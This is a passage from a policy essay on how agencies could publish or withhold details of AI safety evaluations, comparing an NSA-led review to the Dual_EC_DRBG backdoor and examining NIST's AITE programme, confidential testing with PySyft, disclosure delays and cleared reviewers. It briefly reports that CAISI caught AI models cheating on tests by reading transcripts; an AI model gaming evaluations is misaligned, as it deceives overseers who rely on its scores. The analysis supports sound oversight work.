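Publication alone did not protect anyone from the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, though the case is often used to argue for openness. The Canadian company Certicom had discovered the back door by 2005 and tried to patent ways of exploiting and preventing it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the patent application was publicly available in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but it attracted little notice. Experts did notice the 2007 talk, but it didn't lead NIST to withdraw the generator. Disclosure helps much more if someone has a duty to answer objections and give reasons.

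The AI review also resembles the earlier case because the NSA makes a choice that outsiders can't examine. It chose the points on the curve for the generator, and it now chooses the threshold for covered models. Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the generator and found none, but didn't ask whether someone could have. The second question applies to the AI review too. The NSA both protects computer systems and breaks into them, so if a tested model finds an unknown flaw in common software, the agency may be tempted to keep the flaw for its own use. Nothing public suggests it has done so, but a good procedure would make it hard to do unnoticed.

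This history also matters abroad, where cryptographers have had reason to regret trusting NSA advice once before. Daniel Remler, also of the Center for a New American Security, warned that putting an intelligence agency in charge may send the wrong message to allies considering American AI.

The technical comparison with encryption is weaker. People have to be able to read an encryption algorithm to use it, and a good one stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but a set of attack tasks becomes less useful once developers can train on it. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG from the published text, whereas a researcher checking an AI score would need both the tasks and the same version of the model, often with its filters off. A badly chosen threshold delays a safe model or lets a dangerous one through, but it doesn't give anyone secret access to other people's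 computers.

So the history is a good reason to publish who chose a test, how they chose it and what objections they received, but a much weaker reason to publish the attack tasks.

### Secret questions, public scores

NIST is trying out one way to combine secrecy and publication in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, and published the programme's road map on 24 July (NIST, 2026). An organisation with suitable data gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, then publishes each eligible model's name, task, score and margin of uncertainty.

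The programme started with three tests, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*:

| Test | Trials | What NIST measures |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to control quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Average squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | A combined cost of detection errors |

This arrangement deals well with leaked answers, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. It also treats developers alike, because NIST will test models in the order they arrive and post all the results. A developer that expects a bad score can still choose not to take part.

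When test questions are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key the way they did in τ-bench. Developers can also learn from repeated attempts. On a hypothetical test of 3,000 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If a developer submits twenty equally good versions with unrelated mistakes, the best one will score about 91% by luck. Because NIST posts every result, readers could at least see all twenty attempts.

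NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. They also say that NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. The programme is therefore unsuitable for classified questions, such as those in a test on nuclear weapons. At its launch it had results for only one model, and none of its three tests concerned a dangerous capability. It could become a good template for tests of dangerous capabilities, but NIST has so far tried it only on subjects where secrecy matters least.

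### Testing without handing over the data

A developer may not want to give NIST its model, and a hospital may not be allowed to share its patient records. On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit that had worked on a similar pilot in Britain. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The partners will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft.

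With PySyft, a data owner keeps the data on its own server. A researcher writes code for an analysis and sends it to the owner, who checks it, runs it and returns only the result. An evaluator could use this approach to learn how often a model misreads medical scans without seeing the scans.

However, good evaluators want more than a score. CAISI found cheating by reading transcripts, which contain both the questions and the model's answers. If confidentiality rules hide the transcripts, a model that crashed a server in a way the test didn't intend may look like a skilled attacker. The evaluator also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one customers will get. A trusted reviewer could read a sample of transcripts inside the secure system, though someone would have to choose that reviewer. NIST has announced the research but no results, and the uses it mentions, such as measuring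 productivity gains, are less sensitive than testing cyberattack ability.

### Delays and summaries

An agency can also publish everything after a delay. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. An agency that followed this practice and reported a flaw to a developer on 1 March would publish on 30 May, whether or not the developer had fixed it. The fixed date matters because an agency that can extend the delay indefinitely may never publish, as happened with the 2024 red-teaming report.

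Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that the developer can repair for all its customers at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. It makes less sense for a flaw in an open-weight model, whose users need the warning soon. Delay also doesn't help much when a model has a dangerous skill, which may be just as dangerous after 90 days.

Summaries are quicker but easier to misunderstand. "Below the threshold" means little to a bank that doesn't know the threshold. An agency could say more without revealing any tasks. It could report, for example, that the model completed between 10% and 30% of 50 network attacks with its filters off. The bank still couldn't distinguish a model at 11% from one at 29%, and would have to trust that the tasks were sound.

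### Cleared reviewers and reports to legislators

If the details have to stay classified, someone with a security clearance can check them for everyone else. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres for this, including MITRE's security centre, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

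Such a reviewer could have asked in 2004 where *Q* came from and insisted on an answer. But the centres that the Federation names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be less independent of the agency whose work they check than of the developers. The seven experts who helped NIST in 2014 had more freedom, and NIST published their individual reports, but one of them was a Belgian professor who would probably not get an American clearance. An extra review also takes time, and the government may have a model for only 30 days.

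Legislators are another possible audience. Campus Technology reports that the five Democratic senators, in their letter of 3 August, asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The format is sensible because officials have to separate sensitive information from information that is merely inconvenient to disclose.

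Reporting to Congress has limits, too. Members have few staff who could judge a cyber benchmark, and a senator who finds a problem in the annex can't describe it to voters. The agency also writes the report about its own work, so it can leave out whatever nobody asked about. Congress could reduce that problem by writing annual questions into law, such as how many models officials had reviewed, how many they had judged to be covered and how often they had changed the threshold. Officials could answer these questions publicly without describing any attacks.
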